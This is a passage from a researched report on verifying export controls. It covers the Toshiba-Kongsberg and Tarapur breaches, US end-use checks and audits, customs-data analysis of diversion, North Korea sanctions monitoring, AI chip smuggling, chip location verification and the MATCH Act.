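The groups could not easily fix these weaknesses because any member can block a change. Several nonproliferation experts told GAO that by 2002 Russia had held up proposals to put more information in refusal notices. American officials also valued the veto because it let them stop proposals they disliked. Between 2005 and 2012, the missile regime's members also failed to agree on American proposals to change its controls on drones. Beck and colleagues note that a group cannot expel an obstructive member either, because that member would have to agree. They proposed replacing all four groups with a single body that did not depend on unanimity.

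Russia has used its veto much more widely since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI reports that Russia has blocked new list entries in all three groups it belongs to. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments". This does not show that the United States sends fewer refusal notices, but staff who rarely meet their counterparts have fewer chances to explain a refusal or question a partner's sale.

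Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group still function. All three made decisions in 2025 that the European Union later adopted, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). SIPRI notes that members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in Wassenaar, then adopted them individually. Proposals for a replacement body have attracted little support.

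The law firm Hogan Lovells names seven European Union members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, that separately adopted national control lists for emerging technologies, with differences in wording and coverage. In July 2026 the European Commission published a compilation of such lists. Other members may use it to require licences for items on another member's list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

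The Commission also found a way to put blocked items on the common EU list. EU law lets it amend the list to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of the groups, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. EU states in Wassenaar therefore committed to control additional items in the same way, and the Commission gives those commitments as one of the reasons for its updates.

These workarounds restore some of the common controls but not the reporting that goes with them. Wassenaar's members promise to report when they refuse to export items on Wassenaar's own lists. If Finland refuses to export an item that only its national list covers, Wassenaar's rules do not require it to tell Japan, and a Japanese firm may be able to sell the same item without a licence.

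## Two breaches and how they came to light

GAO's auditors studied what governments told one another about their licences. They could not check whether the goods matched the licences, or what a government's partners could do if it ignored them. Two well-documented breaches help answer both questions. In the 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company deceived their own governments to sell the Soviet Union machines for making ships' propellers. In 2001, Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India over the objections of nearly all its partners.

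### Nine axes declared as two

As members of CoCom, Japan and Norway had promised not to sell advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union without the committee's consent. The rules of 1982 and 1983 let companies sell a controller, the computer that guides a cutting tool, only if it moved the tool along no more than two axes at once (Wicken 1988, *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study for Norway's defence research institute). A machine needs more axes than that to cut the twisted blades of a large propeller in one operation.

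In late 1979 a Soviet trade organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find a supplier of propeller-milling machines. The firm's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, helped bring in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba electronics group, which agreed to supply four machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, moved on nine axes at once and could shape a propeller 11 metres across. The Soviet buyers insisted on controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, which signed a contract for about $2 million on 24 April 1981. Japanese export officials were already watching Wako Koeki because it traded with Vietnam, so a much larger trading house, C. Itoh, handled the sale.

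On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry for a permit to export a machine to an electric power utility in Leningrad. It described the machine as a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) recounts that no inspector questioned the model, although it did not appear in the company's sales brochures. Kongsberg likewise told the Norwegian authorities that it was selling a permitted two-axis controller.

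The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1983 and early 1984. Lawyers Toshiba hired to investigate found that the companies had downgraded the machines before shipment and that Kongsberg employees had restored them on arrival, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. Customs officers in Japan and Norway checked papers but rarely inspected the goods. Even if they had opened the crates, they might have found machines that could not yet do what the rules forbade. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million, this time without Kongsberg, and called them drilling machines.

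The people involved had commercial reasons for breaking the rules, and some also thought the rules unfair. Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy. Wicken found that many European engineers regarded the CoCom rules as protection for American industry. Some Toshiba employees said other countries were cheating too, and reported seeing a French-built machine at the shipyard cutting a "very twisted propeller".

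### The insider's letter

Wako Koeki dismissed Kumagai, who then reportedly threatened to reveal the sale unless Toshiba Machine paid him. The company did not pay, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. Kumagai gave a different motive, the security of Japan and the free world, according to a headline indexed in the Congressional Record's *Toshiba Corp* (1987). CoCom told the Japanese government about the letter. The ministry made inquiries early in 1986, but Toshiba Machine's staff lied and destroyed documents, and the ministry closed the case.

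Pentagon officials said they discovered the sale by piecing together clues, and did not credit a letter. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's internal journal, dates the first American intelligence on the machines to early or mid-1986. That was after Kumagai wrote his letter, but the article does not say whether the letter prompted the search. The dates below come from that article, Wicken, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987).

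| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1985 | Kumagai writes to CoCom |
| Early to mid-1986 | The United States protests to Japan, which denies the sale |
| December 1986 | A senior Pentagon official, Fred Iklé, raises the case again; Japan rejects the charge, using information from Toshiba |
| January 1987 | The United States presents its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris |
| 27 February 1987 | Norway's chief prosecutor orders a police investigation |
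| March 1987 | Japan denies the sale again; the American press names the companies |
| 30 April 1987 | Japanese police raid 14 offices and homes and collect two roomfuls of evidence |

Almost 17 months passed between the letter and the raid, largely because the Japanese government kept relying on the suspect's own account. Norway's trade ministry made a similar mistake. It reviewed Kongsberg's licence applications, in which the company had lied, and found no sign of a breach. Norwegian police searched the company's archives on 21 March and confirmed the American charge soon after a visit to Washington at the end of the month. The Norwegian defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, explained the slow start by saying that earlier American allegations had not held up.

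An insider can be valuable in export control because he may know both what a company declared and what it delivered. The licensing officers in Tokyo and Oslo knew only the declaration. The case for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies rests on the same advantage. But Kumagai wrote more than four years after Kongsberg signed its contract, when the machines were already running, and his reported demand for money made him easy to distrust. After his letter, it still took police with the power to seize documents to settle the matter.

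### Penalties in three countries

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year and barred C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to them for three months. Police arrested two senior Toshiba Machine officials, and the chairman and the chief executive of the parent company resigned. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports an estimate that the trade ban cost Toshiba Machine more than $100 million, several times what it had earned from the two sales.

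Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading subsidiary. Police had investigated eight people but had charged only one when a two-year time limit on prosecutions ran out on 4 June 1987. The government then proposed to extend the limit to ten years and raise the maximum prison sentence to five years. Japan raised its maximum sentence from three years to five.

The US Congress wanted to punish the companies as well. The Reagan administration argued that mandatory trade sanctions would make allies less willing to cooperate on export controls and might provoke retaliation. In August 1988, Congress nevertheless passed a trade law that included sanctions against the companies. The prospect of sanctions had given Japan and Norway a strong reason to act quickly once the case was public.

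### How much quieter the submarines became

American politicians claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth. One supporting story was that American submarines had followed a noisy Soviet boat to port and found it much quieter when it next put to sea. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to offset that gain. King's College London puts the alleged damage at $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be much use.

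Wicken gives good reasons to doubt the larger claims. A nuclear submarine's machinery probably made more of the detectable noise than its propeller. The US Navy credited the improvement to many changes, including better power plants and hull shapes, which came mainly with new classes of submarine. One of the quieter classes, the Oscar, dates from 1981, two years before the first machines arrived. American shipyards still finished submarine propellers largely by hand, and Norwegian and American experts seem to have agreed that Soviet workers could make quiet ones that way too, though slowly.

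The machines offered faster production, which mattered to a navy with about 300 submarines. It is unclear which machines made the submarine propellers. Wrubel notes that American officials came to believe it was the five-axis machines, and that the more famous nine-axis machines had been used for aircraft carriers. The sale probably helped the Soviet navy fit quiet propellers to more submarines sooner, but there is little evidence that it transformed the fleet on its own. The sale was a breach regardless of its effect on submarine noise, because the rule limited the number of axes.

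### The drive for a common standard

CoCom's members had agreed on what to control, but each decided how hard to look for cheating. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, according to figures Wrubel cites, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. At a special meeting in July 1987, the members promised to give more attention to licensing and enforcement.

CoCom's members agreed on the outlines of a bargain at Versailles in January 1988. CoCom would shorten its control lists, and members would stiffen penalties, hire more inspectors, share intelligence on suspicious traders and press countries outside CoCom to cooperate. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (Lachica and Browning, 1988) explains that exporters stood to gain because the United States could eventually drop the licences it required for sales to its partners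 if it could trust their controls. It had issued about 36,000 of these licences the year before, out of 104,000 in total. By 1990 the project was called the "common standard level of effective protection" (National Academies, *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*).

Before the common standard, a government could answer a complaint by saying that a company had deceived it. Afterwards, its partners could ask whether it had enough staff, technical knowledge and legal power to discover the deception. Japan raised the number of people examining export licences from 40 to 62 in 1987 and planned to have 103 in 1988, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Other reforms dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. Japan brought in outside technical specialists, who might have noticed an unfamiliar model number, and let its inspectors demand reports from companies other than the suspect. Norway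 planned random checks of companies' internal procedures.

But each member enforced the standard through its own laws. When a National Academies delegation visited Europe in 1990, nearly everyone it met thought their own country's controls were adequate, but British officials believed some CoCom partners were allowing controlled technology to be re-exported. They also feared that once the European Community removed its internal trade barriers, controls would weaken towards those of its least strict member.

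### Fuel for Tarapur

Russia's promise was simpler. As a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it had agreed to require full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, except for deals that predated the 1992 rule and exceptional cases in which a transfer was necessary for safety. Russia had reaffirmed its commitment to the guidelines in May 2000, according to *Russia, India Sign Secret Nuclear Energy Accord* (Wagner, 2000).

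On 16 August 2000 Russia agreed to supply low-enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, in western India. International inspectors monitored those reactors but not all of India's other nuclear facilities, and India had a nuclear weapons programme. China, then outside the group, had stopped supplying Tarapur after India's nuclear tests in 1998.

A Russian news agency reported the deal at the time, so nobody needed an informer to find out about it. GAO records that at a special meeting of the group in December, 32 of 34 members declared that the shipment would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. The group had 39 members, so five apparently took no part. Russia shipped the fuel anyway, in January 2001 according to GAO and in February according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*.

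Russia invoked the safety exception, which covered cases where depriving a reactor of fuel could create a nuclear danger, by saying that the reactors needed the fuel for their "safe operation". An American official told Wagner that the deal did "not come close" to meeting the requirement. Disarmament Diplomacy's *India Tests Ballistic Missile, Receives Uranium from Russia* (2001) quotes a Western diplomat as saying that the reactors should not operate if they were unsafe, and that fresh uranium had no bearing on their safety. That seems right as a reply to the argument Russia made. Russia could have made a stronger case by identifying a specific danger in leaving the reactors without fuel, but the published accounts of its argument mention none.

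Russian diplomats also argued that India's tests had made it a nuclear-weapon state in practice, so looser rules should apply. This argument is hard to reconcile with the safety argument, since a country exempt from the rule would not need an exception to it. India still counted as a state without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The group had no procedure for ruling on the dispute and no penalty to impose. Several governments and the European Union sent protests to Moscow. In *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (Reeker, 2001), the US State Department called on Russia to cancel the arrangement.

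Five years later Russia supplied Tarapur again, and this time it notified the group that it was using the safety exception. Dawn's *Russia rejects US plea to delay supply* reported that Russia refused an American request to wait. The United States was in a weaker position to object by then, because it was negotiating its own nuclear agreement with India. A State Department spokesman accepted that India needed fuel, but said that such deals should follow steps India had yet to take, Rediff reported. In 2008 the group gave India a waiver that permitted the kind of trade its members had criticised Russia for. American policy towards India explains the waiver better than the Tarapur shipments do, but Russia had faced no visible penalty for supplying India before it was granted.

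### Finding a breach and stopping one

The propeller machine case was a failure of detection. Japan had authority over the offender, so once police had the evidence it could arrest people, stop a company's trade and change the law. In the Tarapur case, enforcement failed, because Russia's partners knew about the shipment months in advance and nearly all agreed on what the rule meant, but none had authority over Russia. More licensing officers would not have helped with Tarapur, and a penalty for governments would not have revealed the extra axes on Toshiba's machines.

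The two cases also differ in who broke a promise. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg disobeyed their governments. Japan and Norway had required licences, as they had promised, although Japan's repeated denials after December 1985 are hard to excuse. At Tarapur, the government that supplied the fuel broke the promise itself, at least in the view of 32 members. Nobody appears to have accused India of misusing the fuel, which went to reactors under international inspection.

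In some cases it is harder to tell whether only a company broke the rules or its government did too. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten presses for shaping metal. The US government supported the sale because French firms already sold such machines, and investigations found that they had done so without CoCom's approval. France never admitted this, according to Wrubel, and CoCom turned Cyril Bath down. If a government knew about an illicit sale by one of its companies, the sale also breaches the government's promise, but officials told GAO that it is sometimes impossible to learn whether the government knew.

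From 1998 to 2002 the State Department sent at least 34 diplomatic protests to 11 members of the supplier groups besides Russia, questioning whether exports they proposed were consistent with their commitments. GAO does not report how many of these exports went ahead or how many were within the rules, so the protests can't be treated as a count of breaches. They do show that diplomats sometimes learned of a doubtful sale early enough to argue against it.

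### The breaches nobody found

Known cases cannot show how often companies or governments cheat, because successful cheating is not discovered. After the Kongsberg scandal broke, Norwegian police found from the company's records that it had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union since 1974. Most were of little military importance and could move a tool along three axes at once, one more than the rules allowed. But the company had broken the rules for about 13 years, and the full extent became known only because investigators were looking into one unusually large sale.

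Other suspicions never became firm cases. In August 1987 the CIA told American officials that it had strong but inconclusive evidence of illegal microelectronics sales by Toshiba's parent company. The alleged deals included a computer-chip assembly line sold to East Germany in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*. Japan promised a complete investigation and then denied any wrongdoing. One Pentagon official wanted the CIA to report only what it could prove in court. *The Toshiba Case* warns that under this standard, governments will often have strong evidence of a violation that they cannot use.

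Politics also affects which breaches become public. Wrubel writes that before 1987 the United States overlooked evasions by its allies for fear of breaking up CoCom. Wicken believes that the Pentagon's export control office, which wanted to keep controls strict, probably leaked the Toshiba case to the press while Congress was considering loosening them. The number of known breaches therefore depends partly on when governments found it useful to complain.

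## Following goods after export

A licence records what a buyer has promised to do with the goods. A government can check whether the buyer kept that promise by sending someone to inspect the goods, or by searching trade records for signs that they went elsewhere. The best public evidence on both methods comes from the United States, which stations inspectors abroad and whose auditors published two reviews of the inspectors' work in 2026.

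### Inside an end-use check

An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to confirm who has the exported goods and what they use them for. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices dual-use exports, makes two kinds. In a pre-licence check, it looks into whether the buyer is a genuine business that could plausibly use the goods before the sale goes ahead. In a post-shipment verification, it checks that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as declared.

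The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which dealt with exports diverted to Russia and Belarus, sets out five steps:

1. An analyst searches shipping records, licences and intelligence for risky shipments and proposes a check.
2. The analyst notifies the foreign government or the company, and the visiting officer arranges a date through the American embassy.
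3. The officer goes to the place where the goods should be, looks for them and collects evidence.
4. The analyst records the result within five days and recommends a rating, which a supervisor confirms or changes.
5. After a bad result, the analyst puts the company on an internal watch list, so that later licence applications get closer scrutiny. The analyst may also open an investigation or propose the company for a public list.

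A favourable rating means the buyer is complying with the licence and the regulations. An unfavourable one means the officer found signs of a breach, such as a machine at the wrong address. The third rating, "unverified", means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or had no office at the address it gave.

Before a visit, analysts try to get from the exporter the licence, the invoice, the shipping papers and a technical description. With these, an officer can confirm that the right machine is at the right address and that the company there does the business it claimed. Past use is much harder to establish, and a dishonest buyer has had notice of the visit. Computers pose a further problem, because an officer can count the servers in a data centre without learning who rents them over the internet.

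### How many checks, and how good

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It had made more than 1,400 in 60 countries the year before, according to a draft amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026). Only 54 of the 1,840 took place before the goods left. The rest could discover a diversion but came too late to prevent it. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it visited the buyer before shipment in roughly one case in 560.

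Few people do this work. In January 2024 the bureau had 11 export control officers in nine places abroad, including two officers in Beijing, according to Senate testimony by Kurland (2024), a senior enforcement official, in *Improving Export Controls Enforcement*. Kessler (2026), the bureau's head, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* that by July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. The job titles differ, so the real increase may be smaller. Kessler also asked Congress to raise the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669, and said that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

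The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) compared the number of checks in China and Hong Kong with the number of American exports there.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
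| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

That is one check for about every 14,600 exports. With so few checks, much depends on choosing the right shipments and acting on the results. The ratio does not measure how many diversions the bureau missed, since most exports are harmless.

The auditors found problems with both. Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open in the bureau's files months or years later. Officers never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. In the other 76 cases, most of the visits had taken place, but nobody had closed the file on time. As a result, analysts failed to start preliminary investigations in five cases and left the Chinese parties off the watch list in 13. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the bureau's software could not alert anyone to an overdue check.

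Analysts were no more systematic in choosing targets. In the Russia audit, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that one analyst searched transactions from the past 12 months while another went back five years. None of the analysts had made a formal risk assessment, and most did not mention using the bureau's main targeting guide. The auditors also examined the files of 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence. In seven cases, the analysts could not find any supporting documents, including the officer's report of the visit.

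Officers made 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The State Department runs a separate programme for weapons exports, and just under a third of the cases it closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. Both agencies pick suspicious cases on purpose, so the shares of unfavourable results, about one in 18 and one in three, depend as much on the choice of cases as on the honesty of buyers.

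### When the host state refuses

An American officer has no general right to enter a foreign factory. If the host government will not arrange a visit, Washington can only impose consequences on the buyer. The first is a place on the Unverified List, which names foreign companies that American officials could not check for reasons outside their control. In 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security described a listing as a "red flag" that required exporters to examine a deal more closely. A listing now also restricts the use of exceptions to the licensing rules and adds record-keeping duties.

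In October 2022 the bureau added deadlines to the list. Kurland explained that a government has 60 days to allow a check, after which the bureau may put the company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, the bureau may move the company to the Entity List, whose members need a licence for American goods and seldom get one. China had not allowed a check for more than two years before the policy, so the checks in the table for 2021 and 2022 were presumably in Hong Kong. In the year after the policy began, the bureau completed more than 130 checks in China. It also put 31 parties there on the Unverified List in 2023 for failing to schedule checks in time.

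Kurland credited the new policy with the change, and the timing supports him. But China also lifted its strict pandemic travel restrictions that winter, which would have made visits easier even without the policy.

The deadlines put pressure on a host government only if the bureau acts when they pass. None of the 29 unverified checks related to Russia in 2022 led the bureau to add a company to the Unverified List, and only 8 of 65 did in 2023. Analysts told the auditors that they should have proposed companies for listing in 19 of the remaining cases. One company had not answered the bureau's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody put its name forward.

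The Entity List has also since become a weaker threat. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote in a July 2026 letter that the bureau had added no entries since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. She also cited press reports that it had declined to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Two weeks earlier, Kessler had told Congress that enforcement was much stronger than before, citing a rise in penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Both accounts can be true, because fines mostly punish exporters within reach of American law, while the Entity List targets foreign buyers beyond it.

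### The 1991 proposal for CoCom

American officers check American goods. In 1991 *Elements of a New Response*, from a panel of the US National Academies, proposed a system of visits for all of CoCom. The committee would reverse its usual presumption and approve sales of listed dual-use goods to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe for civilian use, provided that the buyer accepted verifiable conditions. The contract would allow periodic visits, some of them unannounced, but only for selected items.

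The panel named four possible inspectors without choosing among them. The last column of the table gives an assessment of each, based on the cases already described.

| Inspector | Model the panel cited | Main advantage and drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's own enforcement agency | None | Can prosecute its own exporters, but may be lenient towards national industry |
| A joint team from the members | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Less tied to any one exporter, but members must agree on its staff, budget and powers |
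| The exporter | American distribution licences, under which the government reviewed a firm's transaction records | Knows the equipment, but may lose a customer by reporting a breach |
| Private companies certified by CoCom | None | Can inspect goods from any member, but may depend on whoever pays |

The McDonnell Douglas case shows both a benefit and a risk of relying on the exporter for information. The company discovered the diversion to Nanchang through its own inventory, but it had earlier overstated how firm its airliner contract was.

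British officials objected to the whole idea when they spoke to a National Academies delegation in 1990, a year before the panel published. They said that East European promises not to divert goods were suspect at best. They thought checks would be useful only if continued for the lifetime of the equipment, and doubted that anyone would pay for that. They also expected any such scheme to extend American jurisdiction further into other countries' trade.

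The panel's list of inspectors partly addresses the last point, since a joint team or a private firm would not be an American agency. Limiting visits to selected items would also reduce the cost. But a machine tool can work for decades, and a buyer who passes ten annual visits can still move it before the eleventh. Duration is less of a problem for AI chips, because newer models make them much less valuable within several years, although inspectors would still have to return during those years.

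### Reading diversion in trade statistics

Analysts can find signs of diversion in customs records without entering a factory. Both the exporting and importing countries record most shipments, and most countries use the same basic codes for types of goods, so analysts can compare what one country reports sending with what the other reports receiving.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain gave their analysts a common set of goods to look for. In July 2023 they identified 38 types of goods, including electronics and machinery, that Russia was seeking for its weapons. By February 2024 they had expanded this Common High Priority List to 50.

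As a hypothetical example of the comparison, suppose that in 2021 the allies record exports of $2 million in listed electronics to a small country bordering Russia, and that country records imports of $2.1 million. This difference is expected, because import values usually include freight and insurance. In 2023 the allies record exports of $30 million, but the country records imports of $9 million.

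The first warning sign is that exports have grown fifteenfold. If the country has no new industry that needs the parts, someone is probably buying them for resale. The second is the $21 million gap between recorded exports and recorded imports. Freight cannot explain the gap, because including it raises the import figure. Some goods may still have been in transit at the end of the year, and customs officers may have entered others under a different code. Much of the rest may have gone straight to Russia without ever clearing customs in the country named on the papers. If that country also reports selling $8 million of the same goods to Russia, most of the $9 million that did arrive has been resold there.

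National totals don't include company names, so investigators next have to look at individual shipping records. They might search for importers founded after February 2022, then visit them or ask the exporters what they know. Customs codes are also much broader than control-list entries, so controlled and ordinary chips may share a code. To address this, a National Academies panel proposed in 1991 adding a marker for controlled goods to standard customs documents so that computers could trace them. CoCom's import certificates had provided a paper trail for individual sales, but the panel expected freer trade among members to remove much of it.

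American analysts still do most of the searching by hand. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that they were using spreadsheets to search millions of shipping records because their software could not combine data from different sources or flag risky transactions. The auditors concluded that the bureau had no real way to measure how much its checks improved compliance.

Sharing customs data helps because the records to be compared often belong to different governments. By January 2024 the United States had a data-sharing arrangement with the European Anti-Fraud Office, which has access to customs data from all 27 EU countries. It had also formed a group with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand to exchange information on smuggling networks. Neither arrangement required the consent of Russia, which belongs to three of the four supplier groups.

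### Eleven states watching North Korea

In 2009, the UN Security Council set up a panel of experts to investigate compliance with its sanctions on North Korea. The panel published 20 reports, but Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024, and its mandate expired on 30 April (Security Council Report, *May 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). That October, eleven states formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States.

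The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team has no power to inspect anything in North Korea or Russia. Its members pool intelligence and add material from public sources, international organisations and private researchers. Its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), found that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 and more than 11,000 troops late that year. It also reported that Russia had supplied air defence systems in return and far more refined oil than UN rules allowed.

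The quality of the evidence varies. The report credits many findings only to "an MSMT participating state", so readers cannot judge the original source. The findings about missiles are among the best supported. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, examined wreckage in Ukraine and found Korean characters on some parts, as well as the number 113, which may stand for 2024 in North Korea's calendar. North Korea and Russia both acknowledged the troop deployment in April 2025.

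The figures for ammunition are much less certain. One member estimated that Russian ships had delivered up to 9 million rounds in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group, used public information to estimate that 4.2 million to 5.8 million rounds were delivered over a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025. The member's total covered more types of ammunition, which may explain part of the difference.

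The second report covered computer crime. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, it estimated that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The third, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covered North Koreans working abroad to earn money for their government. The team acknowledged that it could not independently verify everything in the media reports it used. Before publishing, it notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond, and it included replies that contained new and substantive information.

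Some governments have acted on the findings. Argentina froze assets and investigated a woman suspected of laundering money for North Korean computer workers, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger. Vietnam and Laos also took steps, according to Greig's *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (2026), whose headline wrongly attributes the team's report to the UN. In late October 2026 the eleven states and the European Union issued a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions. North Korea called the statement a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

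The team shows that like-minded states can continue monitoring after a rival has vetoed a wider body. Its findings seem most useful where a host government is willing to act but lacks information. They influence Russia less, because it knows what it has received and has openly confirmed part of it. Russia can also dismiss the team as a group of its opponents, which was harder to do with a panel that the Security Council had created.

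### Smuggled AI chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. Chips are harder to follow than machine tools because they are small, valuable and useful in almost any data centre. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of its servers to China. According to the indictment, the servers went through front companies in Southeast Asia. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

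The alleged scheme was worth about 20 times the annual budget of the bureau's enforcement unit. Peters (2026), who heads the unit, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that there were also arrests and indictments over chip smuggling in Texas and Florida, and that violators were exploiting the unit's small size with more diversions and more complicated networks. These cases show that investigators can find large schemes, but nobody can work out from them what share of smuggled chips gets through.

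Peters also wanted higher fines and thought the maximum for a small sale was too low to deter anyone. The maximum is about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal sale, whichever is greater. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay the maximum of $252 million for exports to a company on the Entity List, which implies sales of about $126 million.

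Inspectors also have to keep up with changing rules. At a hearing in July 2026, officials confirmed for the first time that Nvidia's H200 chips had begun shipping to China, Legis1 reported. Warren objected in her letter that the bureau had recently given G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, access to advanced chips without a licence. As legal sales grow, finding a chip in China becomes weaker evidence of a violation. An officer has to establish whether a licence covers that particular chip, which requires a record of who bought it and where it went.

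### Chips that report their location

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for stronger enforcement against the diversion of AI computing power, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update*. Building location verification into chips could supplement visits. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be fitted with a means of verifying their location before they are exported.

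One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal can travel more than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, too close to be in mainland China.

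A smuggler can delay a reply and make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. The obvious attack is to extract the key and have another device in Singapore answer. Slow networks can also make a chip look suspicious when it is where it should be, and an offline chip sends no reply. The method would therefore work best for choosing which data centres to visit. Even a perfect location report would not show who was using the chip or for what, which is a separate problem in schemes that count chips to verify limits on AI training.

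### The MATCH Act and the allies

American controls on chips depend on the Netherlands and Japan, which make machines needed to produce chips. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and Japanese firms make other essential equipment. Both countries introduced licensing rules for advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, after the American restrictions, but the three governments still do not control the same items. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges a "lack of alignment" with partners and says it is a particular concern for chipmaking equipment and components.

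The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allies a deadline instead of relying on persuasion. According to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If an ally had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from that country. Servicing matters because complex machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance, so a supplier can still influence how well a machine works years after selling it.

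The bill deals with the first of the three questions, what an allied government does, and has little to do with how a buyer uses a machine. American officials could do much of the assessment by reading the allies' published rules. They would find it harder to judge whether the Dutch or Japanese government applied those rules as strictly as the US government wanted, because licensing decisions are mostly confidential.

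The Dutch objection resembles the British one of 1990. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the Netherlands would not have its policies dictated to it. He also thought the MATCH Act would put European industry at a disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). His immediate aim was to get the act removed from the annual US defence bill, which made it much more likely to pass. In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they were meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). The act was then still a proposal.

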